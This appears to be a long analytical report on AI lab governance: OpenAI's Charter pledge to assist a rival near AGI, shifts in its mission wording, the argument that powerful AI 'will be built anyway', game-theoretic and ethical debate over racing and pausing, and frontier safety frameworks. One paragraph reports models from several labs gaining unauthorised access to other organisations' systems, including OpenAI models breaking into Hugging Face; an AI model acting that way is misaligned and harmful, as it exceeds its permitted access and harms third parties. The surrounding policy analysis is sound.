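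OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows that the company could be much more precise about AGI when money depended on it. Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison recounts a December 2024 report by The Information that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is an odd definition of intelligence, but it sets a measurable threshold. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, a check that never applied to the Charter's promise to assist a rival. On 27 April 2026, new terms removed the AGI clause and made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

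### Whether the trigger had been met

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI should honour the clause, in a post that appears on the developer news site daily.dev as *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*. Altman's predictions by then pointed to AGI in roughly two years, and OpenAI's GPT models were trailing models from Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards. The blogger concluded that OpenAI had met its own condition for stopping.

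This inference is too quick, because AGI can be likely even if no particular rival is likely to build it first. For example, a 60 percent chance that some lab builds AGI within two years could consist of a 25 percent chance that Anthropic gets there first, 20 percent for Google and 15 percent for OpenAI. AGI would then be more likely than not, and OpenAI would be in third place, but neither rival would have a better-than-even chance of getting there first. Leaderboards also rank released models, and the order inside the labs may differ.

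Altman's later statements both strengthen and weaken the case. Not For Private Gain (2026), a September report by staff of two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, cites an interview in which Altman predicted that OpenAI would have something he considered AGI by the end of the year, at least for internal use. If he is right, any lab roughly level with OpenAI must also be close, and its chance of success within two years would be well over half. But the same forecast has OpenAI getting there first, so no rival would have come close "before we do" if that phrase means finishing ahead of OpenAI.

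OpenAI could also say that no rival qualifies as safety-conscious. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, because its own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The March post therefore shows that the number in the clause had become open to debate, but not that OpenAI had broken its word. The trigger is so loosely defined that it is hard to see what could show that.

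### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise to stop and assist. The closest statement in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is under resilience, where OpenAI says it expects that it will sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts" until serious safety problems are solved well enough for it to proceed.

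| | Charter, 2018 | Principles, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "we commit" | "we expect" |
| Trigger | A rival close to AGI, perhaps at better-than-even odds within two years | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems |
| What OpenAI would do | Stop competing and assist the rival | Collaborate before proceeding further |
| Whom it would work with | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project | Governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts |
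| Uses of the term "AGI" | 12 | 2 |

The change of verb matters most, because if OpenAI expects to collaborate and then doesn't, it has made a wrong forecast rather than broken a commitment. The new sentence improves on the old one by applying even when OpenAI is ahead and by not requiring a rival that OpenAI is willing to call safety-conscious. A lab that took it seriously might pause in situations where the Charter would let it carry on. But OpenAI gives no probability, date or measurement for judging when such a period has begun.

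Elsewhere Altman separates forecast, value judgement and plan fairly clearly. He writes that a good future is "not guaranteed" and that power could end up with a handful of companies or with people in general. He then says that OpenAI thinks the second outcome is much better and that it aims to put general AI in as many hands as possible.

The passage on spending is less clear. Altman says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and builds data centres around the world, because of its "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". Believing in a future can mean expecting it or wanting it. If OpenAI expects universal prosperity, investors would want to know how likely it is and how much of it depends on those data centres. If OpenAI only wants it, the belief is not evidence that the spending will pay off.

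OpenAI gives no specific reason for leaving out the promise, and the April text never mentions the Charter. Under the principle of adaptability, OpenAI gives the general reasons that the future is very unpredictable, so it must be ready to update its positions, and that it is now a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019 because it was unsure of the effects. He now calls the worry misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to release its systems in stages and learn from each one. The Decoder, a news site, interprets the principle as OpenAI reserving the right to change course.

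Revising a plan in light of new evidence is sensible. OpenAI might have argued that assisting one rival makes little sense when several others would keep racing, or that the clause was too vague to follow. But it published no such argument, even though Altman promises in the same passage to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

### Two sets of principles at once

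The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the promise intact, according to Not For Private Gain, and OpenAI has legal reasons to keep it there. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The original non-profit kept control. As a condition of not objecting, Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the Charter's principles to execute the mission, as Delaware News (2025) announced. Not For Private Gain lists publication of the Charter among the terms of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on the same restructuring.

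Yet OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 described the company's work as "guided by five core principles" and listed the April ones (OpenAI, 2026). So the company has promised two states that it will follow one document and tells the public that it follows another. A company may have more than one set of principles, and these two are compatible on most points. But only the first would lead a reader to expect that OpenAI would definitely stop competing with a rival if certain conditions were met. The second does not address the question.

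Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on the mission whether it still stands by the promise and how it has prepared to keep it. That request seems modest. Enforcing the promise in court would be much harder, because OpenAI only suggested a trigger and left the terms to future agreements.

### The mission on the tax forms

The restructuring terms also make the wording of the mission more important, because on safety and security matters the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That wording has changed across OpenAI's annual tax returns. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) collected the mission from every return for 2016 to 2024, and notes that the US tax authority can use it to judge whether a non-profit should keep its tax exemption.

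In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to develop digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In its tax return for 2018, the year of the Charter, it dropped a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. The most relevant change came in 2021, when "most likely to benefit" became "benefits", and OpenAI replaced its wish to "help the world build safe AI technology" with a goal of developing and deploying it itself. OpenAI now described the desired result as if it were a property of the technology, and no longer acknowledged that it was choosing among uncertain options.

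The return for 2024 cut the statement down to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This removed the word "safely", which had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier ones referred to "safe" AI technology. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports the removal but wrongly says the mission had always contained the word. The new version also omits the statement that OpenAI is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

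Safety language has also disappeared from OpenAI's account of its founding. The launch statement on its website now says that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible". A launch-day copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has "as is possible safely", as does the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). It is unclear when or why OpenAI changed the sentence.

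Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the 2024 change to the mission, says such changes "explicitly signal" a higher priority for profits than for safety. OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The short wording alone can't show a turn to profit, because it matches the wording of the 2018 Charter, written when OpenAI was still entirely a non-profit. It also undoes part of the 2021 change, since it no longer commits OpenAI to building AGI itself. Ebrahim argues more convincingly that boards are harder to hold to account for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. This is another reason the Charter matters, since it contains promises about safety that the mission leaves out.

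### What the court left undecided

Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned its mission. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took two hours to reject the claims on 18 May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

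The deadline dispute was about when the alleged breach took place. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its caps on investors' profits. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI answered that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Neither side can fairly cite the verdict as a ruling on what the mission required.

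Some of the sworn testimony shows how OpenAI's directors understand their duties. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the non-profit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this overlooks the non-profit's duty to oversee the company's safety decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the non-profit's safety committee, described more active oversight. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review.

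## "It will be built anyway" as a reason to build, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's founders assumed in 2015 that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time with or without them. By 2023 the labs were openly arguing that somebody would develop very powerful AI whatever any one company did, so careful companies should be among the builders.

Scientists used a version of this argument long before the labs did. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how researchers respond when a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a dangerous field: they say that somebody, somewhere, will do the work regardless of her scruples. Bostrom's own "technological completion conjecture" is more careful. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, as long as research and development do not effectively cease. The conjecture is conditional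 and gives no date, so it doesn't predict what will happen by 2030. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, quotes both passages and argues that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought.

### What the labs wrote

In February 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that, because the upside of AGI is so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". OpenAI gives the same reason for a forecast and a value judgement, though someone could accept either one and reject the other. A great upside is a direct reason to want AGI, but it is a reason to think AGI unstoppable only if people can't be persuaded to forgo that upside.

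The word "forever" also makes the claim easier to defend, since a ten-year halt would not contradict it. In the same document, OpenAI said that progress could hit a wall, and that coordination between AGI developers to slow down at critical moments would probably be important. So it thought people had some control over the timing.

Three months later, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the two reasons separately in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the company was building this technology first because it would lead to a much better world, and second because stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that it would be hard to stop because the upsides are huge, it gets cheaper to build every year, more and more groups are trying, and it lies on the path that technology is already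 following. Only something like worldwide surveillance could prevent it, they wrote, and even that might fail.

Anyone can check the claims about costs and the number of builders. The claim about the technological path mostly restates the conclusion. The upsides support the forecast only if other potential builders share OpenAI's optimism, because somebody who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would not expect to gain from building it.

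The three founders didn't explain why stopping would be "risky". A commenter on the forum GreaterWrong complained about this and suggested a possible reason, called a compute overhang. If labs stop training while chips continue to improve and pile up, whoever resumes training could advance suddenly. This is a good reason to worry about some pauses, but a much weaker one to worry about a pause that also restricts chips.

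OpenAI's other proposals in the same statement make stopping look less difficult. It suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. It also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above some threshold. It thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. An authority able to hold growth to a chosen rate could presumably hold it close to zero for a while. In OpenAI's defence, a permanent stop would be much harder to enforce than a limit on growth, because inspectors would have to catch every builder for as long as costs kept falling.

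Some journalists made OpenAI's claim stronger. The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says AI 'superintelligence' is impossible to stop*, replaced "difficult" with "impossible". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that the founders considered superintelligence "inevitable", a word they had not used.

Anthropic distinguished more clearly between what it expected and what it wanted. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but that it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It considered its picture of rapid progress more likely than not, but added that its own work on AI might have biased it, a possibility labs rarely admit. However, "prepare" is an odd word for the company's position, because Anthropic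 trains some of the models whose arrival it anticipates.

Anthropic gave several reasons why a safety-minded company needs to work with the most capable models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how problems and methods change as models grow, and if large models are dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. The company acknowledged that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it started to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

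The best-known wording of the argument is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. It calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" and argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It refers readers to *Core views*, which makes the case for frontier research but does not contain this sentence. The statement is honestly framed as a conditional, but *Claude's Constitution* gives no probability that the condition is true.

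Near the end of the constitution, Askell and colleagues write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI more cautiously, with less commercial pressure and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. Anthropic is betting that it is better to take part and try to shape the technology than to abstain. Askell and colleagues say that competition, shortages of time and resources, and immature science constrain Anthropic's work, but that the company takes "full responsibility" regardless. They also apologise to Claude for any unnecessary harm Anthropic is doing to it, if Claude can be wronged.

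This passage separates what is desirable from what is likely more clearly than any other lab statement from these years. A reader can tell what Anthropic would like to see, what it expects and what it has decided to do. The passage is weaker on causes, because it treats competition as part of a "non-ideal environment" in which Anthropic finds itself, when Anthropic is also part of that environment for every other lab.

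### How much "regardless" assumes

The total risk of disaster is the probability that somebody builds powerful AI within some period, multiplied by the probability of disaster if they do. The example below uses invented figures to show what the bet depends on.

| | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of disaster if they do | Total risk of disaster | Chance of AI without disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
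| The lab joins | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.805 |
| The lab abstains and others barely slow down | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.720 |
| The lab abstains and others slow down more | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.600 |

If the chance of AI being built would only fall to 0.90 without the lab, joining lowers the total risk from 0.18 to about 0.165. If it would fall to 0.75, abstaining is safer. The two options are equally risky at about 0.82. Two people who agree about how careful the lab is could therefore disagree about whether it should exist, because one puts the chance of AI without the lab at 0.85 and the other at 0.80.

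"Regardless" sets the chance to 1 whether or not the lab joins, so the comparison is only between 0.20 and 0.17, and joining is the better choice for any lab that makes AI even slightly safer. This leaves out the lab's effect on that chance, which is what people most need to argue about. In notes on *Core views*, the researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs. A new competitor can attract investors to the field, show rivals what is possible and push them to release sooner, all of which would widen the gap between the first column's figures.

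Even if powerful AI were certain to be built, that would not show that a lab makes it safer by joining the effort. If the lab's entry led everyone to cut back on testing, the chance of disaster might rise from 0.20 to 0.21, and joining would be a mistake. Anthropic argues that commercial success lets it study frontier models and influence policy and industry norms. But that success also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

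Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating the conditions their forecasts depend on. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) guesses that superintelligence is most likely one to three decades away "absent strong action or disaster". Someone who wants to prevent superintelligence can accept this guess and still work to bring about such action.

The calculation so far ignores the benefits of AI, which OpenAI gives as its first reason for building it. Suppose abstaining would cut the chance that AI is built to 0.75. By joining, the lab would add 1.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster, but also about 20.5 points to the chance of getting AI without disaster. Joining is then better unless a disaster would be more than about 14 times as bad as a success is good. Given these figures, people who care mainly about curing diseases soon may well choose to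 join, while those who think disaster means human extinction may not.

Most of the extra benefit, though, comes from making AI more likely, which a lab cannot do if AI is coming regardless. A company that relies on the benefits is arguing that AI is worth building. That may be a good argument, but it needs its own defence, and the company can't use it while also claiming that AI will arrive without it.

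The benefits of AI also need not be lost if nobody builds it in this period, since somebody could build it later. Suppose somebody certainly would, and a disaster is as bad as a success is good. In the case where abstaining cuts the chance to 0.75, abstaining is better if the delay would bring the chance of disaster below about 7 percent, and joining is better otherwise. This leaves out what people lose by waiting, which could be a great deal. Grace points out that delay might be fine for posterity while depriving people alive today of the long lives that advanced AI could give them. She suspects this hope is one of the less openly stated reasons people resist slowing down.

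### When each lab takes the others as given

Suppose three careful labs face the figures in the first two rows of the table. Each sees that abstaining alone would raise the total risk from 0.165 to 0.18, so each joins. But if all three abstained, the chance that somebody builds powerful AI might fall to 0.30. Even if the remaining developers were so reckless that building it carried a 0.30 chance of disaster, the total risk would be 0.09, little more than half the risk when all three join.

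Each lab predicts that the others will build AI, and is right partly because the others predict the same. Stating this forecast can make it more likely to come true, because a lab that says AI is coming regardless gives its rivals another reason to believe it.

Grace uses three games to show when a rival's building is a reason to build. In the first, an ordinary arms race, weapons cost each side one unit, and a side that arms alone takes ten units from the other. Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. In the second, which she calls the suicide race, building by anyone destroys everything, so a rival's project gives nobody a reason to start their own.

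In the third game, building leads to destruction half the time and otherwise leaves the players in the arms race. If the other side builds, a player loses six units on average by building and ten by holding back. If the other side holds back, a player loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both build and one where neither does, and both players would prefer that neither built.

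Grace's payoffs also imply thresholds at which the game changes. A player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. In between, players should match each other, so being able to communicate and check what the other side is doing matters a lot. Grace stresses that she made the payoffs up and that human extinction is not just ten times as bad as the cost of a research programme. The thresholds therefore don't apply to real labs, but the fact that others will build it is clearly not enough to show that a lab should.

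She also built a spreadsheet model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and a player's safety work partly protects the rival's AI too. In one setting, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps the player. Putting everything into safety would cut the player's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. The player should still do it, because making the rival's AI half safe is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Anthropic would reply that useful safety research requires frontier models, so a lab can't drop out of the race and keep doing the research. The case for building depends at least as much on how far that is true as on whether AI is coming regardless.

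Grace complains that the word "we" causes trouble in these arguments. People who say "we" cannot slow down because China would go ahead usually use "we" to mean the United States or their own circle. If only China keeps the US from slowing down, then China is very well placed to propose a mutual slowdown, and someone who can talk to people in China can do something useful.

### Should expected wrongdoing change what one ought to do?

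Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated whether people's own expected failings affect their obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the standard example, in which a student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't.

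Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) is an influential defence of the actualist view.

The main objection to possibilism is that it can require people to do something that will lead to the worst outcome. Under possibilism, Procrastinate would have an obligation to agree even if the student would kill himself after getting no job offers. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and a conditional obligation to decline if she isn't going to write them. The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily, since Procrastinate has no obligation to help just because of her own laziness.

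Actualism also seems to give her obligations that she can't fulfil together. She ought to decline, but she also ought to agree and write the comments, since that would be better still. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer, which is that she is obliged to decline only because she wouldn't write the comments. If she did agree and write them, she would have no obligation to decline, and she would have done everything she ought to do.

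This dispute is about a person's own future choices. Relying on predictions about other people is much less controversial. Even a possibilist can agree that a pedestrian who sees a driver about to run a red light should stay on the kerb, although the driver is in the wrong. So a lab may take its rivals' expected recklessness into account whichever side is right about Procrastinate.

The dispute matters more for predictions about the lab itself. Suppose the lab can join and be careful, with a total risk of 0.165, or abstain, with a total risk of 0.18. Suppose also that, if it joined, commercial pressure would lead it to cut corners, raising the chance of disaster from 0.17 to 0.19 and the total risk to 0.184. The lab is in Procrastinate's position, because joining and being careful is best, abstaining is second best, and joining without being careful is worst. An actualist would tell it to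 abstain.

Matuschak also wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that if the company meant to resist them, it needed to explain at length how it would. *Core views* does mention plans for commitments that would make further development depend on safety standards, with outside evaluation. Those plans are relevant to what the lab would do, while its founders' sincerity mainly shows what they intend. Since the lab asks people to be realistic about its rivals, it should judge its own likely behavior just as realistically.

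The off-the-hook objection also applies to the labs as a group. The leading labs could all hold back, but they predict that they won't. If they were a single agent, "it will be built anyway" would be like Procrastinate saying that the comments won't get written anyway. The comparison is imperfect because no board or executive decides for the whole industry. It fits better when the labs meet to negotiate, or when a government with power over several of them makes the same argument.

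Some of the disagreement may be about words. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) sides with actualism on how to evaluate options, but argues that a further dispute, over which options to compare, is merely semantic. Everyone agrees that a bad act can be better than what the person would otherwise do, and that the person should do something better than either. In AI, joining can likewise be better than abstaining while both are worse than some third option. The constitution compares having safety-focused labs at the frontier with ceding it to others. A lab could also stay at the frontier while pressing its rivals and governments for joint limits, and showing that joining is better than abstaining does not show that the lab should join without pressing for those limits.

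Timmerman and Cohen combine the two views in a position they call hybridism. Their practical "ought" takes people's shortcomings into account, so it can require someone to do a wrong act now to avoid doing a worse one later. The moral "ought" does not take those shortcomings into account, so the act is still wrong. The constitution's two standards, one for a wiser civilization and one for Anthropic as things are, have a similar structure. However, Anthropic does not call building AI under present conditions wrong. It accepts responsibility and describes its choice as a reasonable bet, a more comfortable position than hybridism would give it.

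The philosophical examples also stipulate what the person would do, which nobody can do for a company. *Probabilism*, a later attempt to resolve the dispute, treats the future as open. Labs also have to work with probabilities, which is another reason to state those probabilities.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace's main evidence against inevitability is a list of valuable technologies that societies have slowed or avoided over safety or ethical concerns. It includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. She also cites early research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from different organisms. The researchers themselves organised a moratorium, followed by guidelines that banned certain experiments. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies, although countries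 had no explicit agreement on the matter and the technology might have given China an advantage.

Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think.

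The list shows that restraint is common, but it can't be used to estimate how often attempts at restraint fail, because Grace chose cases in which something slowed down. Her list also includes nuclear weapons, which several countries built. A closer comparison for AI would be a technology that was expected to bring large profits in almost every industry and that rich companies were already selling. Fracking and nuclear energy are the closest examples, but countries that restricted them could still buy energy from elsewhere.

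The list also does not show that restraint was wise. Grace's first example is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is good evidence that a society can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and a strong reason to be careful about which technologies it holds back. The mathematician John von Neumann made the converse point in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes: "What could be done, of course, is no index to what should be done".

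In *On Inevitability*, Borretti questions whether something so centralized can be inevitable. By his count, there were in effect two frontier AI companies in August 2026, both in the same city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars for small advances. He thinks it would have been easier to argue that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable back when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them. His count is too low, since Google's models have also ranked at or near the top, and he accepts that China is in the race. Still, even four or five companies are few enough for governments to find.

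This can be true alongside OpenAI's 2023 claim that costs were falling and the number of builders was growing, because the cost of matching last year's best model can fall while the cost of building next year's rises. In that case, a few governments could slow progress at the frontier for some time, but stopping everyone from reaching a given level of capability would become harder every year. "It will be built anyway" is then a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a delay.

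### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, two weeks after Anthropic published *Core views*, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a delay of this kind. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the early signatories.

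The signatories wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and inclusive of "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Because they were asking every lab's rivals to stop too, a lab could not answer them just by saying that its rivals would carry on. They also quoted OpenAI's statement from a month earlier that "at some point" it might be important for leading developers to limit the growth of the computing power they use to train new models. OpenAI had not said what would trigger such a limit. The signatories agreed with the statement and wrote, "That point is now."

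The signatories argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies and "can do so here", naming human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. These precedents only weakly support their argument, because none was the main product of a fast-growing industry. Eugenics is an especially poor example of a timely pause, since governments sterilised large numbers of people before abandoning it. The signatories also did not estimate how much a six-month pause would reduce the risk, or how likely the labs were to agree to one.

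The labs did not pause. OpenAI's statement on superintelligence, published two months later, did not mention the letter, and its argument about surveillance applies mainly to a permanent stop. The signatories had asked for six months and said they did not want to pause AI development in general. In 2025 the institute published a stronger call to prohibit superintelligence, which 134,015 people have signed. Even that prohibition would end if there were strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably. OpenAI's denial that society could or should stop AGI "forever" does not address either proposal.

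Anthropic had part of a better answer. In *Core views*, it said that if making advanced AI safe proved practically impossible, its role would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous systems. If the problem were nearly that hard, it might instead support halting progress while safety research continued. So the company already thought in 2023 that people might be able to stop AI in some circumstances. It also warned that evidence of such a situation could appear suddenly and be hard to spot. A world that had not prepared to slow down would then have little time to start.

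Some of the labs' fiercest critics have also believed that AI would come regardless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wrote in a passage Grace quotes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world "a year(?) later". Grace replies that even one year could be worth having. She argues that it would give eight billion people more time, and some of them could work on the problem. Governments that refuse to cooperate might change their minds, and public opinion can move very fast, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 was spreading. She also suspects that when people know a delay can't last forever, they tend to treat it as no delay at all.

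## Safety frameworks that depend on forecasts about rivals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Anthropic argued for training frontier models and mentioned plans to tie its own progress to safety standards. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

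In each framework, the lab names a dangerous capability, explains how it will test for it, and sets out the safeguards it needs before going further. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is an AI system that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that may have reached it, Anthropic adds filters that block dangerous answers and guards more closely against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Labs also commonly commit to halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

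### A rule that needs no date

Anthropic uses the term "if-then commitment" for a rule that if a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer will add safeguards or stop. The rule contains no forecast of when a model will cross the threshold, so an executive's hopes about timing can't weaken it. Someone who expects AI to be able to help terrorists build weapons next year can support the same rule as someone who thinks it never will, just as an engineer can ban lorries over 18 tonnes from a bridge without predicting when a heavier one will arrive. Choosing the threshold and deciding how much risk is acceptable still require value judgements.

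OpenAI applied a rule of this kind in 2026. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. The stronger safeguards applied whether or not anyone at the company had predicted in 2023 that a model would reach that level by 2026.

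The people applying the rule still have a lot of discretion. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and "sufficiently" could mean many things. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as the first Critical model appeared. The new rules may well be stricter, since OpenAI was tightening its controls. But outsiders can't rely much on an if-then commitment if the lab can change the required response once the condition is met.

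### Forecasts about a lab's own models

Labs need some forecasts even when a rule contains no date. Testers see only what they manage to get a model to do, so they have to estimate what more skilled users could get out of it. They also have to allow for how much models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy did this by requiring a buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. In October 2024 it dropped the requirement because, it said, the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer needed to be.

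Test results can also be too unclear to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. This was a sensible choice for its own models, but as the company acknowledged, its uncertainty gave other labs and governments little reason to act.

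The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a forecast in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes a lot to automated research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

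On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing and points out that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, already close to the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

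Here a forecast makes the policy stricter. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a lab that waited to observe the doubling might act too late. However, outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publicly discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

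### What the frameworks allow if rivals are careless

Forecasts about rivals usually make a policy looser. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another lab developed or released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other lab. The clause is fairly careful because it depends on what a rival has done rather than what it might do. Its weak point is the judgement about overall risk, since each additional dangerous model may seem to add little risk once one is available.

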